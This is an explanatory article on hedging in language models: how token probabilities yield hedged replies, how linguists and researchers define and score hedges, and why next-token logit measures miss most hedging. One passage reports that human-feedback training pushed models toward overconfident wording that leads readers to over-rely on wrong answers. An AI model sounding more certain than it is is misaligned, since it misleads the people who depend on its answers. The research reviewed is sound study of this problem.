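# Hedging in language models: defining it, scoring it and tracing it inside the model

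## How a language model comes to write a hedged answer

Hedging means making a claim but wording it to show less commitment, as in "probably Koror" or "Koror, I think". People do this all the time, and so do large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers want to know when these models hedge, whether the hedges track the model's own uncertainty, and what inside the model produces them. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), an overview of the field, calls the expression of confidence in words "verbalized uncertainty" and describes models as often overconfident, even where their accuracy is questionable.

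Following that research requires a rough idea of how a model produces text. A model asked for the capital of Palau, for example, may have learned the answer only imperfectly. The capital is Ngerulmud, but Koror, the largest town, was the capital until 2006, and many older texts name it instead. The numbers in the rest of this example are invented.

### From the question to a set of scores

The model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and a few special characters, all from a fixed vocabulary. A small program called the tokenizer first splits the question into these tokens. A common word like "capital" is usually one token, and a rare name like "Ngerulmud" is probably several.

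The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so that the last position in the question can pick up "capital" and "Palau". A feed-forward block (also known as an MLP) then processes whatever has arrived at each position. Neither component overwrites the list of numbers; each computes an update and adds it on. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and they call the numbers inside the model its activations. If $h^{(0)}$ is the list at the start and $\Delta_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds, then the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

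$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_\ell .$$

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the residual stream is the only channel through which components pass information across layers and positions. If an early layer picks up some sign that Palau is an unfamiliar topic, and a late layer raises the score of the word "probably" as a result, the sign must have travelled through the residual stream, so the stream is a natural place to look for the origin of a hedge.

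After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by a matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The multiplication is linear, so researchers can split any token's logit into a sum of contributions, one from each attention head and feed-forward block, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).

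A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function, which *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) sets out along with the rest of the machinery, converts the logits $x_1, x_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}} .$$

Pretend that only four tokens could open the reply to the Palau question:

| First token | Logit | Probability |
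|---|---|---|
| The | 3 | 0.534 |
| It | 2 | 0.197 |
| Koror | 2 | 0.197 |
| Probably | 1 | 0.072 |

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged. The logit for "The" is 2 higher than the logit for "Probably", which makes "The" about 7.4 times as likely, because $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Many studies of model internals use this kind of logit difference as their measure.

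### From scores to a reply

A decoding method then picks a token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "The". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about 7% of replies would open with "Probably". Sampling usually uses a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the four logits become 6, 4, 4 and 2, and the chance of "Probably" drops from 7.2% to 1.4%. A temperature of 0 means greedy decoding by convention, so no reply would open with "Probably".

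How often a model hedges therefore depends partly on temperature, a setting unrelated to what the model knows. Temperature can vary even within a single study. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used a temperature of 0 for multiple-choice questions and 0.7 for short answers.

The chosen token is added to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Suppose the draw produced "Probably". The model then gives "Koror" a probability of 0.5 as the next token and, once "Koror" is drawn, gives the full stop 0.8. The finished reply is "Probably Koror.", which is hedged but wrong. If the draw had produced "Koror" first, the model could still have hedged by adding ", I think".

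A model that writes one token at a time can still prepare for later tokens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, writes rhyming couplets. In about half of the poems, they found internal activity for candidate rhyme words before the model had begun the line, and altering that activity changed the line's last word. Models could prepare hedges in a similar way, but the rhyming result does not show whether they do.

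The probability of a whole reply follows from the same steps. It is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on:

$$P(t_1, t_2, t_3) = P(t_1)\,P(t_2 \mid t_1)\,P(t_3 \mid t_1, t_2),$$

where every term also depends on the question. For "Probably Koror." this gives 0.072 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.029. Over hundreds of tokens such products become vanishingly small, so researchers take logarithms and add:

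$$(-2.63) + (-0.69) + (-0.22) = -3.54 .$$

The total, −3.54, is the log-probability of the reply.

This sum can be computed for any reply, including one the model didn't write. A researcher can feed in the question followed by a fixed reply, such as "It's definitely Ngerulmud.", and read off the probability the model gives to each token of the reply, given the text before it. This is called teacher forcing, after the training method in which the model predicts each token from the true text so far rather than from its own earlier guesses. Because the whole text is there from the start, a single run gives every term of the sum. Researchers can therefore score a hedged wording that the model would almost never produce by itself.

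These probabilities come from training. A model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and developers then adjust it, often towards replies that human raters prefer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared models from before and after the later stages of training and looked at the raters' choices. They identified training on human feedback as a key contributor to the overconfident wording they had found in models from 2023, because raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. A low logit for "Probably" may therefore reflect what raters liked, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model has settled on an answer.

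### A spread of probabilities is not an expression of doubt

In the table above, no first token has much more than half of the probability. This may reflect only uncertainty about phrasing, not about Palau's capital. "The capital is Koror", "It's Koror" and "Koror" all give the same wrong answer, and a model that always gave that answer could still spread its probability over three first tokens. Ferrando and colleagues describe the general problem as tokens with equivalent meanings competing for probability.

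"The capital of France is Paris." and "It's Paris." state the same fact, but any method that works on token probabilities scores them differently, so a model that is certain of Paris can look very unsure (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*). To address this, *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) proposed sampling several replies, grouping those that mean the same thing, and measuring how far the probability spreads over the groups. The grouping is difficult. One standard tool for it is a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When Hoche and colleagues gave such tools pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, the average similarity was only 0.29.

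A model can also express doubt when its next-token distributions are sharply peaked. "I'm not entirely sure, but I believe" is a stock phrase, so once a model has produced the first few tokens of it, each remaining token may have a probability close to one.

In some formats, the spread of probability over tokens does carry information about the answer. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one. For short answers, they showed the model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". Both formats leave the model almost no choice of phrasing, so the spread reflects the competing answers, but they also leave almost no room for a hedge.

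### Tools for looking inside the model

Output probabilities show what a model is likely to write, but not which internal computations make a hedge more likely. Nearly all the tools for identifying those computations work on the model's activations.

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained on a model's activations. Given activations from many replies, some labeled "hedged" and others "plain", it learns a weighted sum that separates the two groups. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe establishes only a correlation, because the model may not use the information the probe finds.

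Activation patching tests whether it does. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. For instance, one could take an activation from a run on "What is the capital of France?", insert it into the Palau run, and see whether "Probably" becomes less likely.

Steering shifts a model's activations in a chosen direction while the model writes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) writes this as replacing an activation $v$ with $v + m \cdot d$, where $d$ is the direction and $m$ the strength. A common way to compute $d$ is to average the activations over one set of texts and subtract the average over a contrasting set. For hedging, the two sets could be hedged and plain replies. Researchers use steering for more than single words. *What Can We Actually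 Steer?* (2025) covers 50 behaviours, from punctuation habits to personality traits.

A single neuron in a language model also tends to respond to many unrelated things, a difficulty that transcoder features address. A transcoder replaces the feed-forward blocks with many units, only a few of which are active at any moment. Each unit is a feature, and many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas. The replacement is imperfect. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report that their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases.

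An attribution graph shows how such features influence one another and the output token. Its nodes are mostly active features and input tokens, and its edges measure how much each node adds to the next. Researchers prune whatever contributes little. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas to features that promote the word "Austin". When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

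They also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph covers a single prompt. In an overview by researchers from several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare a graph to an execution trace, because it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not, directly, how it adds in general. Each graph also explains the output at a target token, which makes the method awkward for studying hedging, since hedging can appear anywhere in a reply.

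### Why the wording matters to readers

Someone who asks a chat assistant about Palau normally sees only the sentence, not these probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the resulting gap between the model's confidence and the reader's: the model assigns its answer a probability of 0.46, and a person who reads its explanation puts it at 0.95. In their experiments, with 301 participants and answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, people who read the default explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. The gap narrowed when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence.

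Other work that *U-Lens* (2026) reviews links hedges and statements of confidence to trust, reliance on the model and task performance. Zhou and colleagues measured reliance directly. They showed 25 people hard questions about national capitals with only the opening of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up later. People chose to rely on the agent nearly 90% of the time after confident openings, and to look the answer up about 90% of the time after hedged ones. They relied on plain openings, which had no marker of confidence, about as often as on confident ones, so these readers treated the lack of a hedge as a sign of confidence.

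This game used an imaginary agent and questions chosen so that people would not know the answers, so reliance may well be less lopsided in ordinary use. But a follow-up suggests that misplaced confidence does lasting harm. Participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether their decision had turned out well. In one version, the agent gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and participants' scores stayed lower in the later rounds, when its wording was reliable again.

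## Deciding what counts as a hedge

"I think it's", one of the openings that Zhou and colleagues showed their participants, is a hedge by almost any definition. Other wordings are harder to classify. "Koror is more or less the capital" softens the claim, but the speaker may know the facts exactly. "I don't know" expresses more doubt than most hedges, but it makes no claim about Palau's capital. Two researchers who classify such cases differently can report different hedging rates for the same replies.

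### What linguists have counted

The linguistic use of the term goes back to Lakoff's *Hedges* (1973, first printed in 1972), which defined hedges as "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". Lakoff was writing about category membership, which he held to be a matter of degree, so that a robin is more of a bird than a chicken is, and a chicken more than a penguin. "Sort of" fits the middle of the scale. Lakoff judged "a robin is sort of a bird" to be false, because a robin simply is a bird. He considered "a penguin is sort of a bird" true or close to it, and "a cow is sort of a bird" false.

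These judgements don't depend on what the speaker knows. An ornithologist could say that a penguin is sort of a bird. Lakoff's list of hedges also includes words that strengthen a description, such as "very" and "especially". He roughly estimated that a man of 5'7" is tall to degree 0.3 but very tall only to degree 0.1, so "very tall" is a stronger claim than "tall". The list doesn't include "probably" or "I think", though Lakoff called it far from complete.

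His degrees measure how well a word fits a case, rather than the probability that it fits. Someone who has measured a man's height can still consider him tall only to degree 0.8, because he is a slightly doubtful case of "tall". A probability of 0.8 that he is tall may instead reflect missing information, such as when the speaker has never seen him.

Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, studied how physicians in a paediatric intensive-care unit talked to one another, and divided hedges into approximators and shields. Approximators change the content of a claim, and include adaptors, such as "sort of", and rounders, such as "about" in "about 400 metres". Shields leave the content unchanged but show how the speaker stands towards it. A plausibility shield, such as "I think" or "probably", marks the claim as the speaker's uncertain opinion, and an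 attribution shield, such as "according to the nurse", assigns responsibility for it to someone else. Gribanova and Gaidukova, in *Hedging in different types of discourse*, later applied this classification to interviews and political speeches.

A shield such as "I think" seems to change how committed the speaker is to a claim. Gribanova and Gaidukova describe shields as modifying the truth value of an utterance, but saying "I think the capital is Koror" doesn't affect whether Koror is the capital.

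Ken Hyland, who studied hedges in scientific articles in the 1990s, used a broader definition. He included wording that shows a lack of full commitment to a claim, and also wording chosen to avoid stating the claim flatly. A biologist who writes "these results suggest" may be wholly convinced and still want to leave colleagues room to disagree.

Research on language models is mostly concerned with the plausibility shield, because that is where a model's doubt about its answer would show. Under this narrower definition, a hedge is wording that reduces the speaker's commitment to a claim they still make. This includes "probably Koror" but excludes "very tall" and "about 400 metres". The biologist's "suggest" also counts, because the definition is based on wording, whatever the motive.

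### The listener's definition

The simplest way to apply such a definition is to count plausibility shields from a fixed list, but this leads to obvious mistakes. A list that includes "doubt" would flag "There is no doubt that it's Koror" as a hedge, and would miss "Koror?" because it contains no hedge word. A yes-or-no count also treats all hedges as equal. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) points out that it puts "I'm almost sure" and "I have no idea" in the same group.

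Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, start from the effect on a listener instead. They define the uncertainty that an utterance expresses as

$$VU(U \mid C) = 1 - \Pr(P \mid U, C),$$

where $P$ is the claim, $U$ is the utterance and $C$ is the context. The probability is the one that a listener would give to the claim after hearing the utterance. In their example the context is the question "What is the 29th largest city in England?", and the claim is that Bournemouth is that city. One speaker answers "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" and another answers "Bournemouth". If a listener gives the claim a probability of 0.5 after the hesitant answer and 0.9 after the plain one (invented numbers), the expressed uncertainties are 0.5 and 0.1.

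This definition doesn't require a list of hedges. "Hmm", a question mark or a phrase missing from any list counts as a hedge if the listener notices it. The definition also allows for degrees of hedging and depends on context, so a one-word reply like "Bournemouth" can count as a full claim.

Yona and colleagues had proposed nearly the same quantity from the other side. They define the decisiveness of an assertion $A$ in a reply $R$ to a question $Q$ as

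$$\mathrm{dec}(A; R, Q) = \Pr[A \text{ is true} \mid R, Q],$$

so expressed uncertainty is one minus decisiveness. They add that the listener must judge purely from the reply. Without that condition, a listener who had the population tables to hand could ignore the wording altogether, and a flat falsehood would come out as highly uncertain.

Even listeners who use no outside facts can differ in how much they trust the speaker. Suppose a trusting listener assigns Bournemouth a probability of 0.95 after the plain answer and 0.5 after the hesitant one, while a wary listener assigns it 0.6 and 0.4. Both rank the two answers the same way, but the plain answer has an expressed uncertainty of 0.05 for the trusting listener and 0.4 for the wary one. Comparing two wordings is therefore safer than relying on an absolute value, unless the researcher holds the listener fixed.

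Both teams replace the listener with a judge model, a second language model that rates the text, but they ask it different questions. Yona and colleagues ask how likely the assertion is to be true. Ji and colleagues ask how certain the answering model is of its answer, which departs slightly from their own formula. The two questions usually have similar answers, but they would differ for a statement like "I'm absolutely certain, because I dreamt it", which expresses certainty but would convince almost nobody.

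### Word, assertion or whole reply

The formulas apply to one claim at a time, but a reply may contain many, so Yona and colleagues treat a reply as a sequence of assertions, each with its own decisiveness. In their example, a reply calls Barack Obama an American politician and then gives his birth year as 1961, with "I think" before it and "but I'm not sure" after it. Scoring each assertion separately shows that only the birth year is hedged. A count of two hedging phrases, or a label of "hedged" for the whole reply, would not show this.

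The assertion is the natural unit for comparing what a model says with what it knows, because a model can be sure of one claim in a reply, such as a person's profession, and unsure of another, such as a year. A single score for the whole reply hides this difference. If the two assertions have a decisiveness of 1.0 and 0.4, the average is 0.7, the same as for a reply that hedges both claims mildly. Counting hedge words can count the same claim several times, as in "I think it may possibly be Koror", which has three hedges but only one claim.

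Whole-reply labels are enough for someone who only wants to know whether an assistant ever admits doubt. They also let the researcher avoid dividing the text into assertions, which requires judgment. For example, "He was born in Honolulu in 1961, I think" could be one assertion or two, and if it is two, it is unclear whether "I think" applies to the place as well as the year.

A reply that names alternatives is harder still to classify. Both teams use the example of an answer about when a character in the television series *Criminal Minds* becomes a profiler, which places the event in season 6, "in either the first or second episode". Yona and colleagues divide this answer into one assertion for each episode, while Ji and colleagues keep it whole and give it a decisiveness of 0.5. The answer hedges on each episode but also asserts, without a hedge, that the event happened in one of the two.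 Yona and colleagues call naming alternatives implicit uncertainty, and restrict their study to explicit hedges.

### Wording that resembles a hedge

Abstention causes the most trouble in practice because the two teams treat it differently. Both give their judge the sample reply "I don't know which episode you're referring to." Ji and colleagues give it a decisiveness of 0.0, placing it on the same scale as mild hedges, at the far end. Yona and colleagues give it 1.0 with an empty assertion, but only as a placeholder. They exclude non-answers from their results, reasoning that a reply without an assertion has no decisiveness to measure.

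How a researcher scores abstentions can change the average uncertainty reported for a model. Suppose a model gives ten replies, of which eight are plain answers with a decisiveness of 1.0 and two are "I don't know". The average expressed uncertainty is 0.2 if the abstentions are given a decisiveness of 0.0, and 0 if they are left out. None of the replies contains a hedge, so the 0.2 measures how often the model abstained. Reporting hedges and abstentions separately avoids this confusion.

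Refusal also leaves the question unanswered, but for a different reason. A model that replies "I can't help with that" to a request for a dangerous recipe may be able to give it. The terms overlap in the literature. Ji and colleagues use "refusal rate" for the share of trivia questions that a model declines to answer, where the usual reason would be missing knowledge.

A vague speaker still makes a claim, but a weaker one. "Obama was born in the early 1960s" commits the speaker fully to a range of years. A speaker who is unsure of the exact year can give the range instead of hedging. Yona and colleagues tested an instruction that asked models to do this and, separately, instructions that asked them to hedge. The listener's definition works here only if it is applied to the claim the speaker made. If it is applied to "Obama was born in 1961" instead, the vague answer seems to express doubt,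 although nothing in it is tentative.

Statements about chance can also be mistaken for hedges. In "a fair coin may land heads", "may" describes the coin, and the speaker has no doubt about the claim. The same is true of "smokers are more likely to develop lung cancer". Uncertainty can also come from an ambiguous question. In an example from Yona and colleagues, a model asked when the first Harry Potter film came out could reply, "If you mean the global premiere date, the answer is 4 November 2001." The opening clause specifies which date the model means and doesn't express doubt about it. Yona and colleagues left ambiguous questions out of their experiments for this reason.

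A model can give a numeric confidence without changing how the claim is worded. Researchers often ask it to add a figure, as in "Koror (confidence: 60%)", and the answer is still worded plainly. If the model writes "I'm about 60% sure it's Koror" without being asked for a figure, the figure is part of the wording, and a listener would treat it like any other hedge.

Politeness is harder to separate from hedging. "You might want to check the date" softens a suggestion and needn't express doubt about any claim. "I think you may have the date wrong" hedges a claim, but a tactful person who knows the date is wrong could also say it. A definition based on wording has to count this sentence as a hedge, even though the text alone can't show whether the speaker has any doubt.

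Boilerplate disclaimers are hard to classify because some carry no information. When Yona and colleagues prompted models to hedge uncertain answers, some replies changed only by adding the phrase "As of my last update". One model, for example, put it in front of its earlier answer that Mexico last reached the World Cup quarter-finals in 1986. Yona and colleagues list this among the hedged answers. The phrase carries some information here, because Mexico could have reached a later quarter-final after the model's training ended, but it would carry none in front of "Mexico hosted the 1986 World Cup". A disclaimer that appears in every reply also gives a reader no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

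### Hesitancy as a style

Some hesitant phrases may be there mainly because careful writing tends to sound hesitant. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) proposes separating this "performed hesitancy" from genuine epistemic marking, which ties a claim to evidence or to a definite degree of commitment. Genuine marking includes modal verbs such as "might", adverbs such as "probably", and phrases that name a basis for the claim, such as "judging by the biopsy results". Performed hesitancy consists of complexity tokens, which call a matter difficult without giving a reason ("deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers"), and meta-epistemic gestures, which refer to a condition or perspective that the writer never specifies ("from a certain perspective").

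Bakhshi applied the scheme to 225 argumentative texts: 75 by human experts, 75 by human non-experts and 75 by four models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

| Markers per 100 sentences | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Performed | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |

The models used performed markers at about twice the human rate, while their rate of genuine markers fell between those of the two human groups. The comparison isn't quite even, because the models were instructed to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, whereas the human texts were ordinary published pieces. Bakhshi suspects that the instruction reduced performed hesitancy, but it could just as well have increased it by encouraging phrases like "it depends". A language model also annotated the texts, and nobody checked its reliability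 against human coders.

Bakhshi also combines the two per-sentence densities into one score, the genuine density divided by one plus the performed density, and takes a score above 1 to mean that genuine markers outweigh performed ones. But because of the one added to the denominator, the score can be below 1 even when genuine markers outnumber performed ones. Human experts used about five genuine markers for every performed one, yet their average score was only 0.267. The separate densities are easier to interpret.

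The bigger difficulty is that the scheme identifies "genuine" hedges by their wording. A writer who has no idea why an experiment failed can still write that it "probably" reflects sampling variance, and the scheme counts the adverb as genuine. "It depends on how one defines causation" is listed as an example of performed hesitancy, but it may be correct in a discussion of causation. Bakhshi accepts that the scheme captures only surface markers and that judging the writer's underlying state of knowledge requires close reading. The genuine group also includes "certainly", "clearly" and "we measured", so its density doesn't measure how often a text hedges.

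For work on single claims, the listener's definition does part of this sorting. "The relationship between consciousness and neural activity is deeply nuanced" doesn't make a listener doubt any particular answer, and would hardly affect a decisiveness score. But if a model puts "I think" in front of everything out of habit, "I think it's Koror" would still lower the score. Detecting this habit requires many replies and an independent estimate of when the model is unsure.

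### Eight hard sentences

The sentences below are possible replies to questions about Palau. The middle column applies the narrower definition, based on commitment.

| Sentence | Hedged? | Where definitions disagree |
|---|---|---|
| "It's not impossible that the capital is Koror." | Yes, heavily | A word list may have no entry for the double negative, or may treat "impossible" as a sign of certainty. |
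| "According to the guidebook, it's 'probably Koror'." | Not by the speaker | The hedge belongs to the guidebook. "According to" is still an attribution shield, and a listener would remain unsure about Koror. |
| "The capital is Ngerulmud, which I think is on the island of Babeldaob." | Only the side remark | A whole-reply label marks the answer as hedged, although the capital itself comes without a hedge. |
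| "The capital is Koror and the currency is the US dollar, but I'm not certain." | Yes | The late hedge could cover both claims or only the currency. |
| "Koror is sort of the capital." | No | This is a hedge in Lakoff's sense. A listener would also become less sure that Koror is the capital. |
| "It's either Koror or Ngerulmud." | Each town yes, the pair no | A study of explicit hedges leaves it out, and a score depends on which claim the researcher picks. |
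| "I don't know, maybe Koror?" | Yes | A scorer who stops at "I don't know" records an abstention and misses the guess. |
| "The capital may move again." | No, as a claim about what is possible | Read as a prediction that the capital will move, it is a hedged one. |

Several of these disagreements disappear if the researcher writes down the claim, such as "the guidebook favours Koror" or "the capital is one of these two towns", before scoring the wording. But people can agree on the claim and still interpret the double negative or the late "but I'm not certain" differently. One listener may take "not impossible" to mean unlikely, and another may take it to mean there is a fair chance. For sentences like these, it makes sense to collect several readings and report how much they differ, since a single number would hide the ambiguity.

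## Why the next token is a poor measure of hedging

Collecting several readings of a sentence requires the whole sentence. Many studies of model internals instead use a single-token target, which is one output token, or a contrast between two, whose score represents the behaviour to be explained. For hedging, the target could be "Probably" as the first token of a reply to the Palau question.

### The logit difference and its appeal

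The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of one candidate next token minus the logit of another. For "Probably" and "The" in the earlier table, this difference is −2.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate its use with two landmarks. A model completes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the score is

$$LD = \text{Logit(Paris)} - \text{Logit(Rome)}.$$

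For activation patching, the model also runs on "The Colosseum is in", with and without an activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. The effect of that activation is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{Colosseum}}}{LD_{\text{Eiffel}} - LD_{\text{Colosseum}}},$$

which is 0 if the copy changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the preference for Paris. The same calculation works for patching between the questions about Palau and France. Suppose the difference between "Probably" and "The" is −2 for Palau and −6 for France (invented numbers). If copying the output of one attention head from the Palau run into the France run raises the difference from −6 to −5, that head has an effect of 1/4.

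In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare several measures and trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. One reason is that different components' contributions to the logit difference very nearly add up, as do their contributions to a single logit, whereas a component's effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. In the Palau table, adding 2 to the logit of "Probably" raises its probability from 7% to 37%. Had the logit started at −3 instead of 1, the same addition would have raised the probability from 0.1% to only 1%.

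A logit difference also shows partial effects. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) treats a patch that halves the difference as significant even when it flips almost none of the model's predictions. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both logits equally. If a sentence mentions John and Mary and the next word should be "Mary", a component that only favours names over other words doesn't change the difference between the two names' logits.

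The practical advantages are at least as important. A single run of the model gives the score, without sampling replies or using a judge model. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, describe judging long replies as expensive, subjective and difficult to align with internal activations. The score is also differentiable, so a researcher can calculate how a small change in any activation would affect it. Two forward runs and one backward run are then enough to approximate the effect of patching each attention head, whereas exact patching needs a separate run for each head.

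The logit difference can mislead even on simple tasks, because it can rise when the first token's logit rises or when the second's falls. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that merely damages the model pushes all tokens towards equal probability, which raises any difference that started out negative. In the France example, such a patch would move the difference from −6 towards 0 and make the damaged component look like a source of hedging. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately. Another option is the KL divergence, which compares the full next-token distributions of two runs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out that KL divergence can't be negative, whereas a change in logit difference can be positive or negative. But KL divergence still covers only one position in the text.

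### Where hedging doesn't fit

A single-token target works for the Eiffel Tower prompt because the researcher knows where the answer will appear, few tokens can express it, and the token "Paris" is enough to identify it. A hedge in an ordinary reply meets none of these conditions.

Hedges, like plain answers, have many wordings that compete for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem for multiple-choice questions put to GPT-2 and GPT-3. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which means nearly the same but isn't on the list, and so rank "puddle" above "whirlpool bath". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition can't change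 the chosen answer if the probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. But a hedging rate is a total, so every hedge missing from the list lowers it even when that condition holds.

Measuring hedging by the next token would require a long list of target tokens. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) used Google's Gemini model to extract hedging phrases from radiologists' sentences, and 42 phrases appeared at least ten times each. The most common was "or", with 373 cases, ahead of "likely" with 239, but few researchers would choose "or" as a target token. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the wordings of uncertainty as "numerous and diverse". It uses nine tokens, including "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait", but only to locate places in a model's reasoning where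 the model probably expresses uncertainty. The most frequent by far was "wait", which may introduce a recheck of a calculation without softening any claim.

Hedged and plain replies can also begin with the same token. "I think it's Koror" and "I can confirm it's Koror" both start with "I", and "It's probably Koror" and "It's Koror" both start with "It". Some recent models hardly vary their first token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) reports first-token probabilities on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The top first token had an average probability of 0.995 for Gemma4-31B-it (a version of Google's Gemma model trained to follow instructions), 0.974 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.653 for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

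The openers were mostly words like "First", "Let" and "To", and were poor predictors of what followed. When Kim and No forced Gemma4-31B-it to start with its twentieth most likely token instead of its most likely one, accuracy went from 96.66% to 96.63%. They measured correctness on maths problems, not hedging. But if a model opened its factual answers with "The" 99.5% of the time, a first-token hedging score could never exceed 0.005, however often the model hedged later in the sentence.

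In "Koror, I think", the hedge follows the claim, so its position depends on the claim's length. Measuring the token after "Koror" doesn't solve this, because a comma there could introduce either "I think" or "which is the largest town". The scores at that position also apply only to replies that begin with "Koror", so a researcher would need to repeat the measurement for many other beginnings.

Even an obvious hedge word at the start may not hedge the answer. "Perhaps surprisingly, the capital is Ngerulmud" states the capital without hedging. In "Probably the best-known town is Koror, but the capital is Ngerulmud", the hedge applies only to the remark about Koror. According to *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026), a shared task at the CoNLL conference in 2010 established that expressions such as "may", "suggest"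 and "I think" are hedges only in some contexts.

Negation adds to the difficulty, because a hedge such as "I'm not sure it's Koror" and a confident answer such as "I'm not guessing, it's Koror" both begin with "I'm not". A score for the next token can't take in words that the model hasn't written yet. With a finished text, a researcher can check the neighbouring words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses a word list and excludes a marker if a word like "not" or "never" occurs within the three tokens before it.

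Finally, a single-token score measures how likely a hedge word is, not how much the wording weakens the claim. The example hedges in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) range from "almost certain" to "unlikely", and one sample answer contains both "I think" and "I could be mistaken". A model that always writes "It's almost certainly Koror" hedges every reply slightly. Another might write "I could easily be wrong, but I think it's Koror" in a tenth of its replies and state the answer plainly in the rest, so it hedges less often but more strongly. Raising the logit of one hedge word makes that word more likely, but doesn't move a model from mild hedges to strong ones.

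The next token is also a poor measure of other behaviours that extend over a whole reply. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues accept token-level measures for narrow behaviours, such as mentioning a wedding, but consider them insufficient for flattery or writing style, and score whole responses instead. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view about instruction following, which a model must sustain throughout its output.

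### A score that misses most of the hedging

An example with invented numbers shows how large the errors can be. Suppose a model answers the Palau question many times, and each reply starts with one of four tokens. Replies that start with "Probably" or "Perhaps" always hedge the answer, and some of the others hedge it later in the reply.

| First token | Probability | Share that hedges | Hedged replies | Hedged replies after the intervention |
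|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.55 | 40% | 0.22 | 0.055 |
| I | 0.30 | two thirds | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probably | 0.08 | 100% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Perhaps | 0.07 | 100% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.57 | 0.405 |

If $p_t$ is the probability of first token $t$, and $q_t$ is the share of replies starting with $t$ that hedge, the true hedging rate is

$$H = \sum_t p_t\, q_t = 0.57 .$$

A first-token score adds up the probabilities of the hedge words alone:

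$$S = p_{\text{Probably}} + p_{\text{Perhaps}} = 0.15 .$$

The score therefore misses nearly three quarters of the hedged replies. It also doesn't necessarily rise and fall with the true rate, so the underestimate may not be tolerable.

Suppose a researcher switches off a component that acts only after the model has named the town, and the share of "It" replies that hedge falls from 40% to 10%. The hedging rate drops by more than a quarter, from 0.57 to about 0.41. The first-token probabilities don't change, so measures based on them show no effect. $S$ is still 0.15, the logit difference between "Probably" and "It" is still about −1.9, and the KL divergence between the first-token distributions is zero.

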